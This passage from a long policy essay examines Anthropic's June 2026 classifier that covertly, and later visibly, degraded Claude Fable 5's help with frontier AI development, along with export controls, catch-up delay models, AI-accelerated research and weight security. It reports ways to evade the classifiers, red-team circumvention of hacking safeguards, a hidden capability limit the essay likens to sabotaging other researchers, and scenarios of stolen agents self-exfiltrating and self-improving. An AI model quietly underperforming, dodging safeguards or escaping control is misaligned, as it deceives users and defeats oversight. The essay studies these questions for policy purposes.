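A follower with enough chips may still be unable to rent the best agent, because the company that owns it can refuse access. In a single week of June 2026, Anthropic limited the use of Claude Fable 5 for training other models, and then the US government barred foreign nationals from using it at all. Only Anthropic's restriction was about AI development.

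### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for risky subjects. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

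The launch announcement listed those three subjects. A fourth, "frontier LLM development" (LLM means large language model), appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card's examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure (the software that spreads one training run over many chips) and AI chip design.

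Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but less well, and Anthropic wouldn't tell the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text, which Anthropic has since replaced and which listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the model's input text. Steering vectors are numbers that the company adds to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra parameters, which the company can switch on for only some requests. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

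It is apparently hard to make a capable model worse at one job without disturbing the rest of its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, early prototypes of the safeguard made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning and show signs of apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase those signs.

### Anthropic's reasons

The system card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, in which Anthropic worried that it might be helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. The report listed several ways this could happen: rivals could distil Anthropic's models, learn from leaks or from studying what the models do, or benefit from the investment and chip production that its commercial success encourages. The list didn't mention customers who have Claude do engineering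 work for them. Anthropic had added that concern by June, and the original system card justified the safeguard by citing the ability of recent models "to accelerate their own development".

Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but terms restrain only customers who respect them or can be sued. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless. The distillation campaigns support this, since closing one account does little to stop a reseller that runs 20,000 of them. A classifier, by contrast, checks every request from every account.

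It is less clear whether slowing other developers makes the world safer, and Anthropic gives arguments on both sides. Slower AI development gives researchers more time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and it gives governments more time to write rules. But faster development might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might also lead people to build very advanced AI with training methods similar to today's, which Anthropic considers relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. And they might build it before the world has a huge stock of chips, which could make later progress even more abrupt.

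Those arguments are about the pace of AI development in general. Anthropic emphasises the concern about developers with weak safeguards, and slowing only those developers is easier to defend. But the classifier screens requests without assessing how careful the customer is, so a laboratory with excellent safeguards gets the same refusal as a reckless one.

Anthropic also judged in the same system card that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz sees a tension between that judgment and the decision to withhold the model's help from rivals. The two are compatible if the model helps inexperienced teams most, since an agent can be much less capable than Anthropic's senior engineers and still know much more about distributed training than a newcomer.

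### The protest and the change

People began protesting the limits within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who often disagree about AI safety. Lambert, who trains open models, called losing access in an underhand way "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy would strengthen the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, feared the limits would hold back medical research that relies on AI.

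Anthropic backed down on the evening of 10 June, a day after the release. From then on, flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8, and programmers using the API would be told why a request was refused. The system card's changelog dates the new wording to 11 June.

Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. When a safeguard is visible, someone who wants forbidden help can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, so the classifier has to cover a wide range of related requests. A hidden safeguard gives no such signal, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly and flag fewer innocent users.

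Some arithmetic shows why a wide area is costly. Suppose that a share *p* of all requests really is for frontier development, that the classifier catches a share *s* of those, and that it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The share of flagged requests that deserve it is

$$\frac{p \times s}{p \times s + (1 - p) \times f}$$

If one request in 10,000 is for frontier development, and the classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags one in 5,000 other requests, it will flag about 0.03% of traffic, the same as Anthropic's estimate. Only 31% of the flagged requests will be for frontier development. If Anthropic broadens the classifier so that it wrongly flags one in 500 other requests, it will flag about 0.2% of traffic, and only 4% of the flagged requests will be for frontier development. These inputs are invented, but any classifier that looks for something very rare has this problem.

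Mowshowitz defends the restriction but not the secrecy. He would prefer a visible safeguard to a hidden one even if it were triggered ten times as often, because an innocent user who triggers it knows what has happened and still gets an answer from a good model. With a hidden safeguard, everyone who works on machine learning has to wonder whether a strange answer was deliberate.

The secrecy would have been a serious problem for researchers. Epoch AI and Prime Intellect later measured how well Fable 5 could improve training methods, and neither could have trusted a poor result if Anthropic might have caused it. The secrecy also conflicted with Anthropic's own safety work. The company assesses each new model for the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers, and the hidden safeguard deliberately did a mild version of this.

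Secrecy also might not have fooled a well-resourced adversary for long. Anthropic had published the policy, so a developer could have given the same engineering task to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and become suspicious if Fable 5 did no better. This comparison takes more work than reading a notice, but much less than training a frontier model.

### Who should get the best model's help with AI research

Once the safeguard was visible, the remaining dispute was about whether Anthropic should withhold this help at all.

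The boundary of "frontier LLM development" is unclear. An academic who trains a modest model on several machines uses much the same distributed-training software as a leading laboratory. Safety researchers also train models, for instance to find out how bad behaviour arises or whether a different training method prevents it. Anthropic says the classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, says harmless machine-learning work can trigger them. The guide lists the category among those with few false positives as of September 2026, but doesn't give a rate.

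Users had some reason to be sceptical of Anthropic's classifiers in June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though Anthropic had fixed this by the next day. The fault was in a different classifier. Anthropic has offered vetted biologists a way round the biology restrictions, and a similar programme for safety researchers who train models would answer much of the objection. For now, Anthropic's help page invites people whose legitimate work is blocked to send feedback.

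Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the original safeguard was more about keeping Anthropic's competitive position than about safety. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for other dangers, and Anthropic began using one within two days of the release. But the developer guide's wording still supports his suspicion. It describes the blocked requests as ones that could help develop "competing AI models", which the commercial terms restrict, and doesn't mention the danger of accelerating AI.

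Mowshowitz answers that the safety and commercial motives are both legitimate, and that a company may reasonably refuse to let customers use its product to build a rival one. That is a good defence of the restriction as a business decision, but it doesn't make the restriction good nonproliferation policy. Outsiders can't easily tell the motives apart because both lead to the same classifier. One sign would be whether Anthropic ever exempted a competitor with safeguards as strong as its own, since a company worried only about safety would have little reason to refuse.

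A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested another motive for limiting access. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5 on its internal documents, a customer might be able to extract trade secrets from the model, including methods that took a lot of research and compute to find. This is speculation, since the system card mentions private datasets but does not describe their contents. If it were true, though, an agent could give a follower the leader's unpublished methods without having to rediscover them, and Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to restrict access.

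Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow, because Anthropic went on using its best model for frontier research while denying that use to others. He proposed instead, as quoted in Fortune (2026), that the laboratory with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier work, and that everyone else should have access. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote.

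That conclusion doesn't follow, because other laboratories could use the leader's model to overtake it. The frontier would then advance again, with a new leader bound by the rule. Nobody can reliably check that a laboratory isn't using its own model, either. Howard's rule would share power more evenly, but it would also help dangerous capabilities spread to more developers. Anthropic's policy has the opposite advantages and drawbacks, so the choice depends on whether one is more afraid of a single dominant company or of many developers with dangerous models.

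Lambert argues that one company could not keep control for long. He expects governments to want a technology this powerful either under their own control or open, and he considers an open ecosystem much safer. He also reports that Anthropic's move united his colleagues behind building open models. If restrictions drive more talent and money into open-weight models, the restrictions will stop being useful sooner. The evidence for such a shift so far is the mood among people who were already building open models.

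### The export-control directive of 12 June

Three days after the release, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check users' nationality. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, according to the list of past announcements on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

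The government's reported concern was cybersecurity. Nothing suggests that it acted because Fable 5 could help foreigners train models, so the order is not evidence that Washington sees such help as a threat. The order is easy to confuse with the argument over Anthropic's own safeguard because that argument had ended in a compromise only two days earlier.

The directive does show how quickly a government can take a rented model off the market. It treated the use of a model as an export, much as the November rule on AI chips would later treat remote access to a data center. It was also very indiscriminate. Mythos 5's only users were vetted organisations that defend important software, so an order meant to improve cybersecurity took the model away from them for 18 days.

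The interruption mattered less to a company trying to train its own model, because the order covered only two models and the company could continue with Opus 4.8 or a competitor's agent. Anyone who had used Fable 5 to write training software between 9 and 12 June could also keep that software.

The shutdown further weakens the claim that Moonshot relied on data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. No customer could use Fable 5 for 18 of the 37 days between the two announcements, which left Moonshot about 19 days to collect any data.

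### The safeguard in later models

Anthropic kept the training safeguard and extended it to cheaper models. According to the October version of its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the safeguard applies to both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 mentions only the biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so its readers might think that Anthropic had dropped the training safeguard.

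The help page's examples still include distributed training infrastructure and chip design, but not pretraining pipelines, which were among the examples in June. Anthropic has added the development of kernels, the low-level programs that run on a chip, for "certain non-standard chips". These are only examples, so Anthropic may still block some requests about pretraining.

Anthropic doesn't name the chips. If they include Huawei's Ascend chips, the change is well aimed at Chinese developers, who increasingly have to train on domestic hardware. The agents in the ForgeTrain experiments sped up training much more on Ascend chips than on NVIDIA's.

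Opus 5.5 also has the safeguard. When Anthropic published Opus 5.5's benchmark results, it said Opus 5 had completed any frontier-development tasks the classifiers flagged. The billing rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also cover frontier-development classifiers.

Fable 5.2, released in November, is a less clear case. The late-November version of the developer guide begins by listing models whose classifiers can refuse requests. The list includes Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and even the small Haiku 5.5, but not Fable 5.2. The guide doesn't specify which subjects each model's classifiers cover.

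Anthropic also now charges for requests that the frontier-development classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge is too small to stop a serious developer. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 test requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200. Anthropic could do more by closing accounts that trigger many refusals, but resellers would make that harder.

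### What such a limit can buy

Refusing a request delays a follower only to the extent that the refused model is better than the best one the follower can still use. Suppose that a project involves *W* months of engineering for people working without AI, and that the safeguard affects a share *q* of it. The restricted model would make that share go *a* times as fast, and the best available alternative makes it go *b* times as fast. The delay is

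$$\text{delay} = q \times W \times \left(\frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{a}\right)$$

A project might involve 12 months of work, a quarter of which is affected by the safeguard. If the restricted model would triple the speed of that part and the alternative doubles it, the delay is 12 × 0.25 × (1/2 − 1/3), or half a month. If the alternative is just as good, there is no delay. The formula assumes that the alternative can do the work. If only the restricted model could solve a particular problem, the follower might be stuck for much longer.

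Nobody has published values of *a* and *b* for the blocked tasks. The system card's coding results give a rough idea of how much better Fable 5 was than the alternatives in June. Those results are for Fable 5 as customers got it, with occasional fallback to Opus 4.8.

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (problems from real software projects) | 80% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
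| FrontierCode, Diamond set | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |

Fable 5 was more than twice as good as Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode but barely ahead on command-line work, so a follower that had to go back to Opus 4.8 would have lost much more on some tasks than on others.

The advantage also shrank within months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes that model as close to Fable 5's intelligence at half the price, and Opus 5 takes over when Opus 5.5's classifiers flag a frontier-development task. In Prime Intellect's speedrun test, the open-weight Kimi K3 made about two-thirds as much progress as Fable 5. The gap is substantial, but no company can withdraw K3 or make it refuse. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind, a restriction on a new model can matter for roughly that long, even if every American company adopts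 the same one.

A restriction is less effective if only Anthropic imposes it. OpenAI's terms also restrict competitors, but a contract is much easier to ignore than a classifier. Unless OpenAI and Google also block these requests, a follower that Anthropic refuses can instead use GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are close to Fable 5.2 in ability.

The safeguard also still allows a lot of training work. Opus 5.5 could pretrain a small language model for Singularity-Bench, although some of the requests may have gone to Opus 5. Fable 5 could spend days improving a training recipe for Prime Intellect, which trains its own models. A follower could do much of its research on small models this way, then use another agent or its own engineers for the large training run.

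Even so, Anthropic has probably chosen the right work to block. Agents can already post-train small models cheaply, and anyone can download good software for it. Much less is public about how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips, so expert help with that would benefit a newcomer more than almost anything else. Such work is also harder to disguise, because the classifiers read the files, search results and memory the model uses as well as the user's latest message, and code for a run on 10,000 chips doesn't look much like coursework.

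A determined customer could still divide the work into harmless-looking pieces or look for wording that the classifier misses. The British AI Security Institute found ways around the hacking safeguards in Anthropic's tests of the new model, according to Mowshowitz. The institute needed a few hours to get an answer to a single forbidden question and two days to get the model to do longer work as an agent. Anthropic has published no comparable test of the frontier-development classifier. But a follower would have to keep evading that classifier for months while building and running a pipeline, and Anthropic, which keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, would have many chances to notice.

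## How long the delay would be: a worked estimate

Losing access to the best agent for half a month hardly matters to a follower that then has to wait two years for chips. The total delay depends on which input takes longest to get, and this has differed from case to case.

| Case | Delay or result | What mainly set it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's copy of GPT-3 | 23 months | the decision to try, then compute and engineering skill |
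| DeepSeek's answer to o1 | 4 to 8 months | an unpublished method |
| Open-weight models in 2026 | about 4 to 7 months on most measures | probably compute, partly offset by distillation |
| Distillation campaigns | no start until the teacher is available | access to a stronger model |
| Agents running a pipeline | no public test at frontier scale | know-how for large runs |
| Agents looking for a withheld method | 2% and 15% of the human gain | an unpublished method |
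| A run the size of Grok 4's | affordable now for about a dozen companies | compute |
| Limits on Claude Fable 5 | weeks, if another agent is nearly as good | access to an agent |

A rival is known to have uncovered only one secret in the table, and that secret lasted less than a year. This doesn't show that secrets are usually short-lived, because nobody outside a laboratory can list the ones it has kept.

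### Four waits

Start the clock when a leader first reaches some capability. A follower that wants to train an equally capable model has to wait for know-how, from a team or a capable agent it can use (*A*), for the unpublished methods (*M*), and for enough compute (*C*). Then it has to carry out the training run (*R*). The total delay is

$$T = \max(A, M, C) + R$$

The first three waits overlap because a follower can recruit engineers and look for the leader's methods while chips get cheaper, so only the longest of the three adds to the delay. The training run adds its full length because it can't begin until the follower has everything else.

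If the follower relies on the agent to find the methods, however, it has to wait for the agent and then for the methods. If the agent arrives after six months and takes two more to find the methods, the follower would have them after eight months.

*A* may already be short for a follower that can rent the best agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes an upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to isolate the obscure debugging setting responsible, a task that Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days. Newcomers have no experience of this kind of large-cluster fault. However, an Anthropic engineer had pointed Claude at the problem and given it access to the cluster.

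### How long compute takes to become affordable

Suppose the leader spent *F* dollars on a training run, and the cost of the same capability falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it costs *F*/*g*ᵗ. A follower with 1/*k* of the leader's budget can afford it when

$$\frac{F}{g^t} = \frac{F}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

| Follower's budget | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 4 | *g* = 10 |
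|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the leader's | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| a hundredth | 5.0 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| a ten-thousandth | 10.1 years | 6.6 years | 4 years |

The low value is Karpathy's figure for GPT-2, and the middle value is close to the historical figure for image classifiers. GPT-3 falls between them, with *g* at about 3.2. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* cites a cost of at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and a company that claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price two years later.

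The high value is an assumption about what would happen if AI sped up research everywhere. Better chips alone cut costs about 1.5-fold a year, so a *g* of 4 implies that better methods and data contribute a factor of about 2.7. If methods and data improved twice as fast, *g* would be 1.5 × 2.7², or about 11. Followers would get the full benefit only if the new methods became public.

Know-how also affects the compute wait, because inexperienced teams waste compute. If a follower needs *w* times as much as the leader did, its wait becomes

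$$C = \frac{\ln (k \times w)}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g} + \frac{\ln w}{\ln g}$$

The second term doesn't depend on the budget. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 imply that *w* is about 4 for a newcomer, and with *g* = 4 this adds about a year. An agent that eliminated the waste would therefore save a poor follower and a fairly rich one the same amount of time.

### Four followers

The examples below assume that the leader's final run cost $1 billion, which is between the $330 million estimate for a run the size of Grok 4's and the $3.3 billion that current trends suggest for the largest runs today. Each follower needs 12 months to build an experienced team and uses four times as much compute as necessary. The unpublished methods take six months to spread or be rediscovered. The run takes five months: three for pretraining and two for post-training and testing. All these numbers are assumptions,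 though the six months for methods is in line with the o1 case and with Cottier's guess about the GPT-3 era.

"Know-how free" means that an agent that can do everything an experienced team does is available immediately, so *A* is zero and *w* is 1. The agent doesn't know the leader's secrets. The main figures use *g* = 4, and the ranges run from *g* = 10 to *g* = 2.5.

| Follower | Compute it can get (assumed) | Delay with today's know-how costs | Delay with know-how free |
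|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | as much as it needs, including waste | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| State with restricted chips | a tenth of the leader's | 3.1 years (2.0 to 4.4) | 2.1 years (1.4 to 2.9) |
| Mid-sized firm | $10 million, a hundredth | 4.7 years (3.0 to 7.0) | 3.7 years (2.4 to 5.4) |
| Small group | $100,000, a ten-thousandth | 8.1 years (5.0 to 12.0) | 7.1 years (4.4 to 10.5) |

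The cloud company's delay shrinks by the largest proportion. Today it waits 12 months for a team and then five for the run, a total of 17 months. With free know-how, it waits six months for the leader's secret methods rather than 12 for a team, which cuts the total to 11 months. If it could rent an agent that found the methods in two months, the total would fall to seven. If the methods stayed secret for 18 months, the total would be 23 months whether or not know-how was free. A cloud company that already has a frontier training team, as Google does, would gain nothing from free know-how in this model.

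For the other three, the wait for compute is the longest in every scenario. Free know-how saves them a year, but finding the leader's methods sooner would save them no time unless those methods also reduced the compute needed for training.

The estimate for the state may be too low. If export controls block better chips as well as limiting the number of chips, only better methods and data reduce the state's costs. *g* is then about 2.7 rather than 4, and the delay with free know-how rises from 2.1 years to 2.8.

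The mid-sized firm could wait less time than its row shows by raising more money. If its budget grows by a factor *b* each year, the compute wait falls to ln *k* / ln (*g* × *b*). A firm that tripled its budget every year would wait 1.9 years for compute rather than 3.3. Distillation that cuts the compute needed fourfold, as in the earlier illustration, shortens the wait by one year when *g* is 4 and the budget is flat.

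The small group's figures mean little more than "not soon", because nobody can predict *g* seven years ahead. The group also has little reason to wait, because after about half a year it can download an open-weight model that matches the leader's old one, as long as better-funded developers keep releasing them. The table estimates when each follower could train such a model itself, which matters mainly if nobody releases one or if the follower wants to build the next one.

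### Checking the model against GPT-3 and R1

OpenAI had published most of GPT-3's method, and both DeepMind and Meta had the money and skilled researchers. The model therefore predicts a delay of five months for each, all of it spent on the training run. DeepMind took seven months, but Meta took 23, because about 16 months passed before it started. The model doesn't include time spent deciding whether to try. Established AI companies now routinely follow the frontier, but a government or a cloud company might take a year to decide whether to spend a billion dollars.

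For R1, by contrast, the model overestimates the delay. DeepSeek had a good team and enough compute, so the model predicts six months for the method and five for the run, or 11 in total. The actual delay was shorter, at four or 8.5 months depending on the tests used, partly because DeepSeek already had its scoring rule before o1 appeared. It also didn't need to know how o1 worked to pretrain R1's base model. Without the three months for pretraining, the prediction falls to eight months. That is close to the longer measurement, but with only one case the match could be luck.

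Chinese developers' lags in 2026 support the same conclusion. With *g* = 4, a developer that is still 2.5 times behind in compute after distillation would wait eight months on a flat budget, or four months if its budget grew as fast as the leaders' have. Most measured lags fall in or near that range, but adding five months for a training run would make the estimate longer than nearly all of them. Developers that train models continuously don't wait for a leader's release before starting the next run, so *T* is a better estimate for newcomers than for companies such as Moonshot.

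### Agents speed up the leaders too

A follower could shorten every wait in the formula and still fall further behind if the leaders' agents make the leaders much faster. The evidence on how much faster the leaders have become is mixed.

In October, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google said some components of the work were being automated but people remained involved. But on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

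Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster launch schedule. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, though Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two statements are compatible if AI mainly helps Google finish and ship more versions, which can happen without the best model improving any faster. Google's report is the better evidence on the pace of research because it addresses the question directly, but it predates three of the four releases.

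Anthropic's claims became stronger over the year. In June it said Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged the previous month, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It called the second figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic had also found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

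In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

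The best outside evidence is an estimate by METR, where Cotra works, that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is more confident that the company's training compute hasn't grown fast enough to explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

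The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The lower figure is a reason not to assume that every leading developer has doubled its pace.

### Why ten times the labour might only double the pace

Cotra explains how staff could become several times more productive while the models improve only twice as fast. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods, which multiply each other, so their growth rates add. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to do all the accelerating. Let *m* be the old growth rate from methods and *c* the growth rate from compute. To double the total, methods must grow at a new rate *m*′:

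$$m' + c = 2(m + c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{m'}{m} = 2 + \frac{c}{m}$$

Methods must now improve 2.5 times as fast if compute used to contribute half as much as methods did, and 3 times as fast if the two contributed equally.

Finding methods takes both labour *L* and compute for experiments *X*. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that the two are about equally important:

$$\text{rate of improvement in methods} \propto L^{1/2} \times X^{1/2}$$

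With *X* fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra suggests about ten times, to allow for new ideas getting harder to find. That estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the 12-fold gain that some Anthropic staff informally report.

The same formula suggests that a follower with equally good agents would benefit less than the leader. If it had a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments, it would improve its methods only about a third as fast, since √10 is roughly 3.2. It would probably also run fewer agents. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* raised the possibility in 2023 that, if models became good enough to do research, the largest investors could deploy more and better automated workers and pull further ahead.

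But agents' effect on research is hard to predict from their benchmark scores. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that a shortage of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could both limit how much AI speeds up research. These limits apply to both leaders and followers, but a follower short of chips would reach the compute limit sooner.

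### The lag can shrink while the gap grows

If the leader moves faster, it will be further ahead by the time a follower matches the capability the leader has now. The follower won't wait longer for that capability, though, unless the leader bids up the price of chips. The lag in months and the gap in capability can therefore move in opposite directions.

Suppose a leader has been gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in line with the recent trend, and a follower is seven points, or six months, behind. The leader then doubles its pace to 28 points a year. The table shows where the follower would be a year later, depending on its own pace.

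| Follower's new pace | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 21 points | 9 months |
| 24 points a year | 11 points | 4.7 months |
| 28 points a year | 7 points | 3 months |

In the middle row, the follower ends the year 17 points above the leader's starting position. The leader passed that level after 17/28 of a year, or about 7.3 months, so the follower is 4.7 months behind rather than six. However, the gap in points has grown from seven to 11.

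Public scores may not show all of this, because the leaders' best models are often unreleased. Mowshowitz notes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one can still argue that its underlying pace hasn't changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. Recent internal models make that much harder to argue.

For defenders, the lag is the time they have to prepare, and the gap is their advantage from using the leader's newest model. In the middle row of the table, that advantage would be larger, but they would have about five weeks less to use it.

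## What this means for strategies that depend on secrecy

Secrecy is one way to give defenders more time. If the leading developers keep their weights and methods secret, a few responsible actors might hold the most dangerous capabilities for a year or two while everyone else prepares. Agents that can train models weaken this plan because they help followers catch up without the leaders' staff. They also make failures of secrecy more serious, because the agents themselves become worth stealing.

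### The case for guarding methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for secrecy in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Its chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, calls for protecting weights and unpublished methods. Aschenbrenner thought protecting the methods was more urgent because laboratories were already developing the ones that would matter, thousands of people had access to them, and a rival could offer any of those people a job.

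He estimated that well-kept secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute to American laboratories. By comparison, he thought export controls raised Chinese developers' compute costs about threefold. He assumed that methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a leader that keeps *t* years of progress secret has an advantage of

$$10^{0.5t}$$

Two years of secrets would be worth a factor of 10, and four years a factor of 100. But DeepSeek matched o1 in only four to eight months, and at the same rate, that much progress is worth a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method behind o1 mattered more than a typical few months of research, so it was probably worth more than that.

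Aschenbrenner expected that without the secret methods, Chinese developers would be "stuck at the data wall", short of fresh text for pretraining. He mentioned reinforcement learning as one way past it, and DeepSeek published a working recipe about seven and a half months after his essay. Even if the laboratories in San Francisco had adopted the security he wanted, DeepSeek would still have had the scoring rule central to its method, which it had published four months before the essay.

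He points out that some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But a trading firm doesn't have to show the public what its methods produce. When OpenAI released o1, it showed every competitor that reasoning worked, and companies that sell access to their models also sell outputs that can be used for distillation.

Strict security would slow the leader too. Aschenbrenner thinks a 10% slowdown would be worth it for the country, though not for a company whose competitors don't slow down as well. Over a year, the leader would lose about five weeks of progress, so secrecy would have to delay followers by more than that to be of use. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security good enough to stop a state would slow research a lot, including safety research. If it halved the leader's pace, the leader would lose six months of progress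 a year, which is about how long open-weight models now take to catch up.

Learning secret methods also helps only followers that have the chips to use them. *Is the Cat Out of the Bag* claims that most capable engineers outside the leading companies lag only because they lack compute, capital and intent. That claim is too strong for newcomers, who waste a lot of compute while they learn, but it fits Meta, which waited about 16 months before it began to copy GPT-3. A terrorist group with $100,000 couldn't train a frontier model even if it knew every secret, so what matters is whether it can steal or download one.

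### What a thief would get from a model that can train models

A stolen copy of GPT-4 would have been outdated in a year or two. A model's weights reveal its architecture but not how its developer trained it. Aschenbrenner worried far more about the theft of a model that could automate AI research, because even a thief who started far behind could use it to build the next model.

Today's agents can do some of the work of training new models, so the stolen weights of a leading agent would give a newcomer some of the know-how it would otherwise need a team for. Nobody could close the newcomer's account, and it could train away the safeguards that make the model refuse requests. The stolen model would also be a better teacher for distillation than any that companies rent out, because the newcomer could read its full reasoning and the probabilities it gives to every possible token.

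Clymer and colleagues add that a leaked system can go on improving after the leak. They imagine agents that copy themselves onto the internet, acquire resources and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement. This would still take compute, and their threshold for rapid improvement with "little compute" allows up to 100 times what frontier developers use for training. One hundred times the compute of a training run the size of Grok 4's could cost $33 billion, even at a low price per operation. A state might be able to afford that, but a criminal gang that stole the same weights could only use the model as it was.

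Stolen weights also lose value quickly if others release comparable models. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anyone who stole Mythos 5 on its first day would therefore have had those hacking skills about five months before the public had something similar, and perfect security would have delayed attackers by the same five months.

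### How well companies guard their weights

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights* puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. A company that started this work when it released a model would finish long after others had comparable models.

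Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It doesn't think such states are making this a priority, or that the risk is higher than for other companies' models. But stolen weights would contain all the model's abilities, including any knowledge of how to train other models.

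The admission fits the company's earlier statements. In its February risk report, Anthropic said it had designed its protections to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of the next report, Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet keep out such attackers.

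The size of a model helps to protect it. One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and the time to copy a file of *S* bytes at *r* bytes a second is

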